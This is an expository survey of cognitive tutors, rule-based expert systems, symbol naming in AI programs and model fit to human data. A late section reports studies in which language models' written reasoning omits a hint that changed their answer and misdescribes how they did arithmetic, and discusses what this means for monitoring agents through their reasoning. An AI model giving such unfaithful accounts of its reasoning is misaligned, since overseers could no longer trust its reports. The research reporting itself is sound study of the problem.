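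The algebra tutor produced no gain in 1987–88. It displayed the work in nested boxes, and students could not easily see how the boxes related to the lines of algebra they had to write in the test. Some students already found the material easy, and others often missed class. By 1995 the developers had seen good results only in classrooms whose teachers had spent a lot of time on the project. They began to work with the Pittsburgh schools on what teachers wanted to teach, instead of starting from the skills they could model.

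### The RAND trial

The company Carnegie Learning turned the later algebra tutor into a full course called Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a randomized trial of it in 2014. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) report in *Mastery Learning in Practice* that the trial included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, with nearly 18,700 high-school students and 6,800 middle-school students. The researchers matched similar schools and randomly assigned each to the new course or its existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with mostly different students each year.

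In the first year, the high schools using the tutor did slightly worse than the others, by a statistically insignificant 0.06 standard deviations. In the second year, they did better by 0.21 standard deviations. That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the Institute of Education Sciences, the government body that paid for the trial, reports a similar second-year effect in middle schools, but it was not statistically significant.

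Education Week (2013) reported that Steve Ritter, chief scientist at the software's publisher, Carnegie Learning, equated the gain with doubling what a student learns in a year of high-school mathematics. His comparison presumably reflects how little scores on such tests usually rise in a year. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), a federal review of the evidence, found that the second-year result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the trial having tested two years separately. In May 2026 the Clearinghouse gave the trial's design its highest rating but still did not count either year's result as significant.

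The improvement in the second year probably had something to do with the teachers. Anderson and colleagues noted in 1995 that teachers took about a year to become comfortable with a tutor, and that gains tended to appear afterwards. The trial cannot establish the teachers' role or how much the cognitive model contributed, because schools received a whole course. Students spent about three days a week on classroom work with new textbooks and two with the software, and teachers received four days of training.

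Records of how students used the software make the model's contribution harder to judge. Israni and colleagues examined 18 of the high schools that used the course. The typical student spent 33 hours on the software in the first year and 24 in the second, when scores improved. In the second year, students also left sections without mastering them and worked through topics out of order much more often. Teachers sometimes moved them on so they could catch up with the class or prepare for a state exam. Moving students on early seems to have lowered their scores, which suggests that knowledge tracing was useful. But the course helped most in the year when schools followed it least closely, so the benefit could not have come from students following the software's directions alone.

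Other studies were just as uneven. The What Works Clearinghouse found an average gain of 4 percentile points across the five algebra studies that met its standards, with results ranging from 9 points worse to 19 points better. An early version in three Pittsburgh schools had the best result. In a trial at eight high schools near Baltimore, the company's geometry course lowered scores by a statistically significant 8 percentile points. Every teacher in that trial taught one class with the tutor and one without, so the drop wasn't simply due to differences between teachers.

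### A readable model against a learned one

In *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015), Piech, Bassen and colleagues replaced the readable estimate with a recurrent neural network, which carries a learned summary of the student's past answers from one exercise to the next. Nobody has to specify how students learn or forget. For a course with 50 skills, the Bayesian model has 200 parameters, four per skill, while the network has about 250,000. On a standard dataset from Assistments, a mathematics tutor for schoolchildren, the network predicted students' answers better than any earlier model, with a reported gain of 25 percent.

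Khajah and colleagues found that this comparison had probably been unfair to the Bayesian model. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones. Piech and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.67 for the Bayesian model on the Assistments data, but Khajah and colleagues got 0.73 from the same model, apparently because the original comparison had calculated the two models' scores differently. The network still scored much higher, at 0.86.

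They then asked what information the network could use that the Bayesian model could not. The network could give more weight to recent answers and account for the order of the exercises, relationships between skills, and differences in students' general ability. They added three existing extensions to the Bayesian model: forgetting, a measure of each student's ability, and a procedure for grouping exercises into skills. Adding forgetting alone removed about half of the originally reported gap on the Assistments data.

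| Data | Extended Bayesian model (AUC) | Deep knowledge tracing (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistments, school mathematics | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| University engineering | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| School Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average, the Bayesian model and the network performed about equally well. Khajah and colleagues argued that a network has less to discover here than in recognising images or speech, because exercises and skills already have meaningful descriptions. They conceded that the network took far less thought to design, since they had to work out what the Bayesian model was missing and fix each gap separately, while the network learned to use similar patterns on its own.

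Learned models have since improved, and by 2022 they had the best results on most of the standard data sets, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). Simplification could still help. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, Vie and Kashima (2023) improved the network's predictions by simplifying the part that turns its summary of the student into a forecast. Researchers now usually say that deep models predict better and Bayesian models are easier to understand. *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) and *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) both make this comparison in passing, without testing it afresh. The second paper adds that tutoring systems still use Bayesian knowledge tracing.

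A tutor also needs to do more than predict a student's next answer. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) points out that the original network predicts answers to particular problems but doesn't directly estimate whether a student has learned a skill. Its prediction for a student sometimes fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one, which a teacher would have trouble explaining to the student. Other researchers later altered the method to prevent these shifts. When a tutor has to decide whether a student is ready to move on, an estimate that people can check may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

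### The cost of writing the rules

The developers had to write rules for every correct method the tutor should accept and for common mistakes. They also had to write hints, build the screens students worked on, and add tests to match students' actions to the rules. *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Vincent Aleven and colleagues, 2009) cited earlier estimates of 200 to 300 hours of development for each hour of teaching. At that rate, 50 hours of lessons would take one person roughly five to eight years.

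Their alternative, the example-tracing tutor, does not contain a model that can solve the problem. An author works through an exercise on the student's screen while the software records the steps as a diagram. The author then adds other acceptable routes, likely mistakes and hints, and the tutor compares each student's steps with the diagram. Aleven and colleagues estimated that building a tutor this way took 50 to 100 hours per hour of teaching, and authors did not need to program. A general rule can handle a new equation of a familiar kind, but an example-tracing tutor needs a recorded example or a template that covers it. For many lessons the trade-off was worthwhile, because the student still got help at each step and the author could still read everything the tutor would use to judge an answer.

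Language models can discuss algebra without anyone writing rules for it, but they don't necessarily teach it well. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two tutors based on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). One was an ordinary chatbot. Students who used it did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without a chatbot, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken unaided. The researchers gave the other tutor the correct solution to each problem, along with common mistakes and teachers' advice on hints, and instructed it not to give away answers. Students who used it did 127 percent better in practice than students without a chatbot, and about as well on the exam.

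A trial at Harvard had a better outcome. Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that physics students learned more, in less time, from a tutor based on GPT-4 than from a well-taught class. Neither trial included a cognitive tutor, so they do not show whether cognitive tutors or tutors based on language models teach better, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The Harvard tutor's designers also gave the model worked solutions to the exercises, so in both trials people still wrote down much of what a cognitive tutor's rules would contain. They could read and correct those notes, but unlike a cognitive tutor's developers, they could not trace a bad hint to a particular rule.

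## Do large rule bases stay understandable?

As a program grows to thousands of rules, people can still read any one rule, but they find the whole program steadily harder to follow and change. The clearest example is XCON, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. XCON modelled a task rather than a mind, but it is relevant here because it ran on the same kind of production system as Soar, whose developers built its early versions on the same language, OPS.

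### From 250 rules to 6,200

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where its 90 or so components should go. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this with ordinary programs. In December 1978 it turned to Carnegie Mellon University, where John McDermott built a program called R1. Digital's staff called it XCON (Polit, 1984, *R1 and Beyond*).

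McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes the program's first two years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives its size several years later.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A demonstration version configures simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts have corrected its work on harder orders |
| June 1980 | 500 | McDermott's group has rewritten it |
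| December 1980 | 850 | It has new abilities and many corrections |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

The jump to 750 rules surprised McDermott. He had guessed that the demonstration version contained about half the knowledge it needed, but special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts couldn't list these cases in advance. They noticed what was missing only when the program got an order wrong, so the developers had to add knowledge piece by piece.

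This left a lot of clutter. The group spent about four person-months on the rewrite and found that roughly 100 rules, which only checked whether a goal had been reached, did nothing useful. They removed about 150 more by cutting duplication, replacing groups of specific rules with general ones, and simplifying the program's methods. McDermott concluded that piecemeal growth tends to make a rule base harder for people to understand, and that rewriting can reverse much of this. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

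Some evidence favored rules. In 1980 the developers extended the program to follow a customer's special instructions, an ability nobody had planned for in the original design. This took about 100 new rules and almost no changes to the old ones.

R1's accuracy was harder to judge than its first test suggested. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details that Digital's human configurers didn't work out at all. People at Digital expected it to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon. But from May to December 1980, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. McDermott sorted the problems into five roughly equal groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component data, bad input, and confusion by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected perhaps one order in six.

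The program later did much better. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. These figures presumably come from Digital itself, and the savings estimate depends on what the company would otherwise have spent.

By 1987, Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found the system increasingly difficult to change. If half of its 6,200 rules change in a year, that is about 60 rules a week. Much of this change came from Digital's products. Wright (1993) reports that the company estimated 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed annually, and any program doing the same job would have had to keep up. Still, Wright considers the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid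 to have been XCON's most serious drawback.

### How readable rules make an unreadable program

McDermott prints one of R1's rules in English. It has eight conditions, and someone who knows the hardware could follow all of them. Seven concern a particular module and the space available for it, and the other checks that the program is currently working on the right subtask. When the rule fires, it switches the program to the subtask of checking for panel space instead of installing the module. A reader has to find that subtask's rules to learn what happens next.

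Like other early production systems, OPS favoured the more detailed of two matching rules. This let rule authors handle an exception by adding a rule without changing the general one. But nothing in the general rule then showed that another rule could override it.

A made-up example shows how this goes wrong. A small program fills a cabinet with two slots, and slot 1 is faster. When several rules match, the program fires the one with the most conditions. It works well with the Disk and Printer rules. Then customers complain that their colour printers arrive without the right cable, so someone adds the Colour rule.

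| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | The order includes a disk card, and that card has no slot | Put the disk card in the lowest free slot |
| Printer | The printer card has no slot | Put the printer card in the lowest free slot |
| Colour (new) | The printer card has no slot, the printer is a colour model, and it has no cable | Put the printer card in the lowest free slot and add a colour cable |

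Suppose an order includes a disk and a colour printer. Before the change, the Disk rule fired first because it has two conditions and the Printer rule has one, so the disk card went into slot 1 and the printer card into slot 2. Now the new Colour rule fires first because it has three conditions. The printer gets its cable, but its card takes slot 1, so the disk card goes into slot 2, which is slower. The fix for the printer cable has slowed the customer's disk, even though nobody changed the Disk rule and the new rule isn't about disks.

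The obvious repair is to give Colour a fourth condition, that the disk card already has a slot. Disk then fires first again, and this order is configured correctly. But the new condition has nothing to do with printers and serves only to make Colour fire after Disk. It can never hold on an order with no disk, so the plain Printer rule fires instead and the customer gets a colour printer with no cable, which was the original complaint.

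Faults like these are easy to find among three rules, but R1 typically took about 1,000 steps to configure one system, with an average of three possible paths at each step. Its developers limited the interactions between rules by grouping them into subtasks, so that a rule competed mostly with others in its group. Anyone writing a rule still had to know its group well.

Even a fairly small rule base can be hard to understand if it is badly organised. The US Federal Highway Administration had a rule-based adviser with this problem, and its analysts used a clustering tool to bring out the information implicit in the rules (*MVP-CA Methodology for the Expert System Advocate's Advisor (ESAA)*, FHWA, 1997).

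### Rules that left out their reasons

MYCIN, a medical program that diagnosed infections, had only about 500 rules and could give limited explanations of its reasoning. If a doctor asked why it needed a piece of information, it displayed the rule it was trying to apply. William Clancey assumed that these explanations would make MYCIN a good basis for teaching medical students, and built a tutoring program, GUIDON, around it. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student.

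One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Anyone can read this rule, but the program doesn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can see when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth are the lesser harm. Neither MYCIN nor a student who has only the rule could make that judgement.

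Other rules had conditions whose purpose wasn't stated. One used alcoholism as evidence about which bacteria were causing meningitis, but first checked that the patient was over 17. The age check was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child drinks, not as evidence about the bacteria. Logically the two conditions could come in either order, but if someone swapped them, the program would ask about drinking before it checked the patient's age. MYCIN also tried competing rules in the order people had happened to enter them, so "Why did you ask about this first?" often had no medical answer.

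When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave slow and tentative reasons, so lazy documentation doesn't explain the whole problem. Experienced doctors seem to go straight from evidence to conclusion without consciously working through the biology. Clancey therefore doubted that one set of rules could serve both as an efficient method of diagnosis and as a model of disease. His group built a successor, NEOMYCIN, that separated the medical facts from the strategy for using them. To do this, they spent many hours with the rules' original authors just finding out what the rules were for.

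William Swartout's XPLAIN system, which he described in 1983, recorded the reasons behind a program as it wrote the program. People supplied a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles of treatment, and XPLAIN derived from them a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. It drew its explanations from its record of the derivation. For example, it could explain that the program checked a patient's calcium because high calcium and digitalis can disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way, so a patient with high calcium needs a smaller dose.

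This improves on displaying the rule again, but someone has to write down the underlying facts and principles in enough detail for a program to use them. Clancey's experience with physicians suggests that this can be the hardest part.

### Are rules easier to extend than anything else?

Builders of expert systems often claimed that rules were unusually easy to modify because each one stood alone. Bottaci (1985) disputed this in *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems*. He asked whether someone could add a new fact to the program without revising its existing contents or asking the expert more questions.

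Bottaci started with a toy route-finder that stores each route between two towns as a rule. Adding a route is easy, but a new road can make existing rules wrong. For example, a new road between towns A and B might shorten the journey from X to Y, which previously passed through neither. The rule for that journey would then be wrong, and the programmer could not tell this from the new road alone. Bottaci then reorganised the knowledge so that the program recorded the roads leaving each town and the direction of every other town. It built a route by repeatedly taking the road that pointed most nearly towards the destination. (He assumed a map on which this crude method works.) The programmer could then account for a new road just by adding to a list.

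A medical example modelled on MYCIN failed less obviously. One rule inferred the bacterium klebsiella from a throat culture with a certainty of 0.5. Another inferred from klebsiella, with a certainty of 0.4, that the organism was highly likely to cause disease. Multiplying the two gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.2. The expert then added a reasonable rule that members of the broader class containing klebsiella were highly likely to cause disease, with a certainty of 0.8. The program combined this with the earlier evidence, and the certainty for the throat case rose from 0.2 to more than 0.8.

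The expert had meant the new rule only for organisms that the program couldn't identify. Adding that condition would fix the rule, but every later rule about a class of bacteria would need the same condition. Bottaci's better solution was to store facts about classes separately and add one general rule that the program should use them only if the particular organism is unknown.

He then rebuilt both reorganised programs using frames, which are records with labelled slots, instead of if-then rules. The new versions were just as easy to extend. He concluded that this ease came from how the knowledge was organised, not from the rule format. In his view, Davis and King had confused dividing a program into separate pieces with dividing it into pieces that suit the changes people will want to make.

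Toy programs can't show how often this happens in practice, but the history of R1 fits Bottaci's argument fairly well. Its special-instruction rules were easy to add because the developers had found a way to keep them separate from the main configuration task. Scattering the same knowledge among the existing rules would probably have been much harder.

### Putting the structure back

Digital reached a similar conclusion about XCON and developed a new rule language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), for writing XCON's successor. Programmers using RIME sorted rules by their role in solving a problem, such as proposing a next step, ruling one out, or carrying out the chosen step. A maintainer could then look for a fault among the rules with the relevant role, and had less need to encode the order of events implicitly through extra conditions.

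Soloway and colleagues evaluated how much easier the new version might be to maintain. Digital was still writing it, so they judged the design's potential without years of experience changing it.

RIME divides work among rules in nearly the same way as Soar, where different rules propose, compare and apply operators. A large Soar program therefore starts with some of the structure that Digital had to add later. This structure helps readers find the rules they need, but a new preference can still change which operator is selected in a situation its author never considered. RWA-Soar, the helicopter program, had the same structure, but the military experts who criticised it couldn't correct it themselves.

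Other researchers tried to spare modelers from writing production rules directly. Herbal, developed at Penn State, lets them describe a model using operators and conditions, which a compiler turns into Soar rules. Soar Technology's HLSR was meant to turn a single description into either Soar or ACT-R rules. A short description is easier to read than the many rules generated from it. But the program runs the generated rules, so a modeler who wants to know why it did something odd may still have to read them.

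## Do readable symbol names show what a program does?

People rely on the words in a rule to understand it, but the computer only checks whether one symbol is the same as another. Consistently replacing every name with a meaningless code would not change how the program runs. AI researcher Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built R1) used this point to criticize his own field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). If a programmer calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, he wrote, the name is "merely begging the question" until someone shows that the loop understands anything. He called such names wishful mnemonics and thought they misled the programmer most of all. Paine (2009), in a blog post of the same title, notes that McDermott admitted to making these mistakes himself.

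His remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it did some part of understanding.

### Renaming a small program

In a made-up program for a hospital robot, the pulse reading and the recording keep their names under the test because they refer to a real sensor and a real loudspeaker.

| Rule as written | Rule after renaming |
|---|---|
| If the pulse reading is above 100, the patient is AFRAID | If the pulse reading is above 100, add G1 |
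| If the patient is AFRAID and the GOAL is COMFORT, then EMPATHISE | If G1 and G2 are present, add G3 |
| If EMPATHISE, play recording 7 | If G3 is present, play recording 7 |

After renaming, the program keeps its structure and its links to input and action. When G2 is present, a pulse above 100 still makes the robot play recording 7. The fear, comfort and empathy were the reader's interpretation. The right-hand column makes it easier to foresee that a patient who has just climbed the stairs will hear the recording too. The name GOAL also overstates what G2 does, because G2 is only a switch. The program doesn't check whether the patient has become calmer, or try something else if not.

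TacAir-Soar's operator for gaining lateral separation would be easier to understand without its readable name. If it were called G12, it would still turn the fighter away from the target's flight path and give way to another operator once the distance was large enough. A pilot who watched it for a while could probably work out what it was for.

McDermott's main example had no such links. Programs of the time stored statements such as "happiness is a state of mind" as a connection between two named symbols. Renaming just STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 makes the statement look doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* renames every symbol, after which nobody could tell whether the statement was about happiness or hamburgers.

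### What did AM discover?

AM, which Douglas Lenat built in the mid-1970s, was a much more impressive program, and people argued longer about its names. It started with about 100 elementary concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to investigate and how to form new concepts. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

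Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, examined how Lenat's program AM arrived at numbers. Lenat had given it a definition of equal lists, which compares their first items and then does the same for the rest. AM loosened the definition by dropping the comparison of items, which left only a check that both lists end together, so any two lists of the same size passed. AM then used a heuristic called CANONIZE to find a standard form in which any two lists of the same size would be equal. It replaced every item with T, so three apples and three horses both became T T T. Lenat named the collection of these lists "Numbers".

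Lenat had some basis for the name "numbers", since joining T T to T T T gives T T T T T, which a stranger could recognise as addition without the label. But Haase pointed out that AM had only the lists of Ts. Lenat supplied the idea that T T T stands for every collection of three things when he chose the name. This mattered in practice, because CANONIZE could do nothing further with a list of identical Ts, and AM used CANONIZE only once. A reader who saw the name could expect AM to go on, as a mathematician can, to group numbers by remainder or pair them into fractions.

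AM reached prime numbers with less help from the reader. One heuristic found factorizations with exactly two factors and made them a separate concept. The numbers with such factorizations included the primes. Another heuristic restricted addition to primes, which led to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Lenat later explained why this had worked so well. AM altered short pieces of code in LISP, a programming language with deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to one useful definition often produced another. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that when he applied the same kinds of change to heuristics, they almost always produced useless rules. Lenat and Brown therefore asked in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. Much of it seems to have been in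 the notation, which people had designed. For AM's successor, Eurisko, Lenat designed a new notation that spread each heuristic across dozens of named slots, and small changes again usually produced sensible variants.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. They thought a field could not build on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content nobody had clearly stated. Tom Dietterich, of Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had followed it up to find the causes of its successes and failures. This seems too harsh, since Lenat, Brown and Haase all looked for those causes. But Lenat and Brown's explanation came about seven years after the program, and until then anyone who judged AM by its list of discoveries would have expected too much of it.

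### Who did the hard part?

Renaming symbols doesn't reveal everything a programmer contributes. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992), Chalmers, French and Hofstadter argued that much of thinking is working out which features of a situation matter. A program that starts with a hand-coded description skips this work. One program they criticized was BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, which found scientific laws in tables of data.

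BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to orbit, P. It divided one quantity by another if the two rose together, and multiplied them if one rose as the other fell. It stopped when it found a quantity that stayed constant. The figures below take the Earth's distance and year as 1.

| Planet | D | P | D ÷ P | D² ÷ P | D³ ÷ P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
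| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D ÷ P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them and gets D² ÷ P. That rises as D ÷ P falls, so BACON multiplies these two terms and gets D³ ÷ P², which is 1 for every planet.

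BACON passes the renaming test easily, because nothing in this procedure depends on what D and P mean. But BACON started with a table of just the two right columns, which Kepler didn't have. Yulin Qin and Simon gave students such a table in 1990 without telling them what the numbers stood for, and four out of fourteen found the law. Kepler needed years, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in arriving at such a table.

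The other main target was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which finds analogies between two written descriptions. It pairs statements that contain the same relation, rejects pairings that match one item with two others, and prefers matches that form a large connected system. It can then carry a statement from the first description to the second as a guess. Hofstadter complained that labels such as "heat" and "water" suggested knowledge that SME did not have, because it worked only with the pattern of the statements.

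In the renaming test, renaming a relation in both descriptions doesn't affect SME, but renaming it in only one can stop SME from finding the analogy. The person who chooses the same word for both has therefore already done some of the matching. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998), which defends SME, gives an example. SME can't match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if "louder" and "bigger" are separate relations. It can if someone writes both statements with the relation "greater", applied to loudness in one and size in the other.

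Forbus and colleagues conceded that the complaint about labels was fair for some of their examples. They denied that SME received only the relevant facts, saying that its descriptions usually included irrelevant ones and misleading possible matches. They also pointed to PHINEAS, a program that used SME to build explanations. In one example, PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water, but had no theory of heat. It retrieved a case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal, and constructed a similar process for temperature. The new process required a path for the flow, and PHINEAS inferred that immersion provided one by putting the brick in contact with the water. It then tested the theory by simulating the brick.

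PHINEAS called its new process PROCESS-1, and the researchers called it heat flow. PROCESS-1 is the kind of uninformative name McDermott recommended, and the process still explained the temperatures. This is the best answer to the charge that the labels are empty, although the program started with a symbolic description of the temperatures.

The defenders also made the same charge against Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's group that solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Chalmers and colleagues had offered Copycat as an example of a model in which perception and analogy work together. But its designers had decided by hand which concepts could stand in for one another, and how readily. Burns (1995), in a review of Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, noted that the designers had also written its small processing routines in advance.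 Forbus and colleagues counted 88 relations in a sample PHINEAS problem and 15 in a sample Copycat problem. So the complaint that SME worked only on tiny descriptions was wrong, but neither PHINEAS nor Copycat started from anything like raw observation.

### How a name can earn its meaning

Defenders of named symbols can accept McDermott's test and reply that many symbols pass it. It is reasonable to call a robot's symbol "obstacle" if the symbol appears when something blocks the way, disappears when the way is clear, and makes the robot stop or steer. Its meaning then depends on what the sensors and wheels do. Yudkowsky similarly argues that someone who has watched a beaver gnaw through a log can recognise the next one whatever people call it, while someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may not.

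He adds a harder test: if someone deleted a piece of knowledge, could its owner produce it again? A program that merely stores "seven plus six is thirteen" cannot, so a person has to type it back in. The architectures do better on this test than their critics might expect. An ACT-R model that loses the fact "12 − 8 = 4" can recover it if it has rules for counting down. If someone deletes a rule that Soar learned by chunking, the old impasse returns, and Soar can solve the subproblem and relearn the rule. But MYCIN could never have recovered its rule about tetracycline and young children, because it had no knowledge of teeth or bones to derive it from. TacAir-Soar could not have recovered most of its tactics either.

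The test is strict for people too. Most of us know the date of a distant battle only because someone told us, and Yudkowsky doubts that he could reinvent the idea of mathematical proof. So knowledge that fails the test can still be useful, but the program can't revise it when circumstances change, and someone else has to.

A name like G0034 is useful for a test, but readable names help the people who maintain a program. Johannes Hofmeister and colleagues (2017) asked 72 professional programmers to find faults in short pieces of code. The programmers worked about 19 percent faster when the names were whole words than when they were letters or abbreviations.

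Even an accurate name can be ambiguous. Lenat lists six readings of the entry "Size(Ships) = Large", including that every ship is large, that there are many ships, and that the records about ships take up a lot of memory. He gave these meanings separate symbols in Eurisko and made the program check some names against its behaviour. Each heuristic had a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it was. If the "quick" test took longer, Eurisko could detect and correct this. Lenat expected such checks to be useful when new users added rules without fully knowing what the slot names meant.

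### Text that looks like reasoning

Language models have revived the dispute because many of them write out intermediate steps before answering. The steps are in plain English, so they are even easier to read than rules. But a Soar trace lists the rules that fired, whatever they are named, while a language model's text may describe a sensible method that the model didn't use.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. The texts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned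 it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Both models are now several generations old.

Kaya Stechly and colleagues came closer to McDermott's test in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small networks to find routes through mazes by first writing out the steps of a standard search method. Some networks learned from the correct steps, and others from steps that belonged to different mazes. Both groups solved about half of the new mazes, and the networks trained on mismatched steps did better on some unfamiliar types of maze. Intermediate text can apparently help a network reach an answer even if it doesn't mean what a reader would take it to mean. This may not hold for large models trained on ordinary language.

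*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing depends on the difficulty of the question, which matters for anyone who monitors an agent by reading that reasoning. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, to predict a large model's final answer while it was still writing. On easy factual questions, the probes could often predict the answer early, even though the model kept writing out its reasoning. Stopping at that point cut the text by up to 80 percent with little loss of accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, it cut the text by about 30 percent, so more of the writing probably contributed to the answer.

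### Names for the parts of a network

Researchers who look inside a neural network face McDermott's problem in reverse, because its parts start out unnamed and people name them afterwards. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features. A person or another language model then labels each feature based on the passages that activate it. Researchers score the label by how well a model can use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

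Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The labels scored about as well as labels for trained networks, because even a random network responds differently to different words, and a label such as "the word *river*" can describe that response accurately. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned a concept or uses it for anything.

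A label can also fail on particular cases. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not respond to "short", because a more specific feature for that word responded instead.

Labels are more reliable when researchers have tested them by changing the network. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Features that they labelled "Texas" were active in the steps leading to that answer. When they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The change had the effect the label implied, which is much stronger evidence for the label than a plausible description.

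The same study compared the model's explanation of its arithmetic with its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its answer described the textbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. They could show that this explanation was wrong because they had traced the calculation, but their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

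## Does a good fit to human data show that a model reasons as people do?

A good fit shows that a model's output resembles people's, but not that the model produces it in the same way. A model might give the same answers as people, and it might also take the same time and make the same errors. It might even go through the same process, as ACT-R's builders hope, but that is the hardest to test because nobody can watch the process in a person's head.

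### One curve, two mechanisms

In the digit experiment that Newell modeled, people memorize a few digits and then report whether a new digit was among them. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that they take 440 milliseconds with one digit in memory, 480 with two, 520 with three and 560 with four. One model compares the new digit with each remembered digit in turn, taking 40 milliseconds per comparison and another 400 to see the digit and press a key. Its total time for n digits is 400 + 40n milliseconds, which fits the data exactly.

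A second model compares the new digit with all the remembered ones at once, splitting a fixed processing capacity among the comparisons. With n digits, each comparison runs at 1/n of full speed and takes 40n milliseconds. They all finish together, so the total is again 400 + 40n. Both models also always answer correctly, so more data of this kind could not tell them apart. The mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed in the 1970s that serial and parallel models can mimic each other even in how their times vary from trial to trial. The learning curves from the LISP tutor were ambiguous in a similar way, because a smooth average fits both gradual and sudden learning.

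The two models do differ partway through the comparison. After 80 milliseconds of comparing four digits, the first has finished two and not started the others, while the second is halfway through all four. An experimenter who could force an answer at that moment might tell them apart. Evidence about process has to come from situations like this, where the candidate mechanisms predict different results.

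### What makes a fit persuasive?

Psychologists often treat a close fit as support for a theory. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), called this a mistake, because a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and how likely other results were in the first place.

Suppose a theory of memory predicts that people will recall 60 percent of a list after a day, and they recall 58 percent. This match means little if the theory's adjustable numbers, its free parameters, would have let it fit 20 or 90 percent equally well. It also means little if the measurement is so rough that the true figure could be 20 or 90 percent. And if everyone already expected something near 60 percent, the theory has done no better than common sense.

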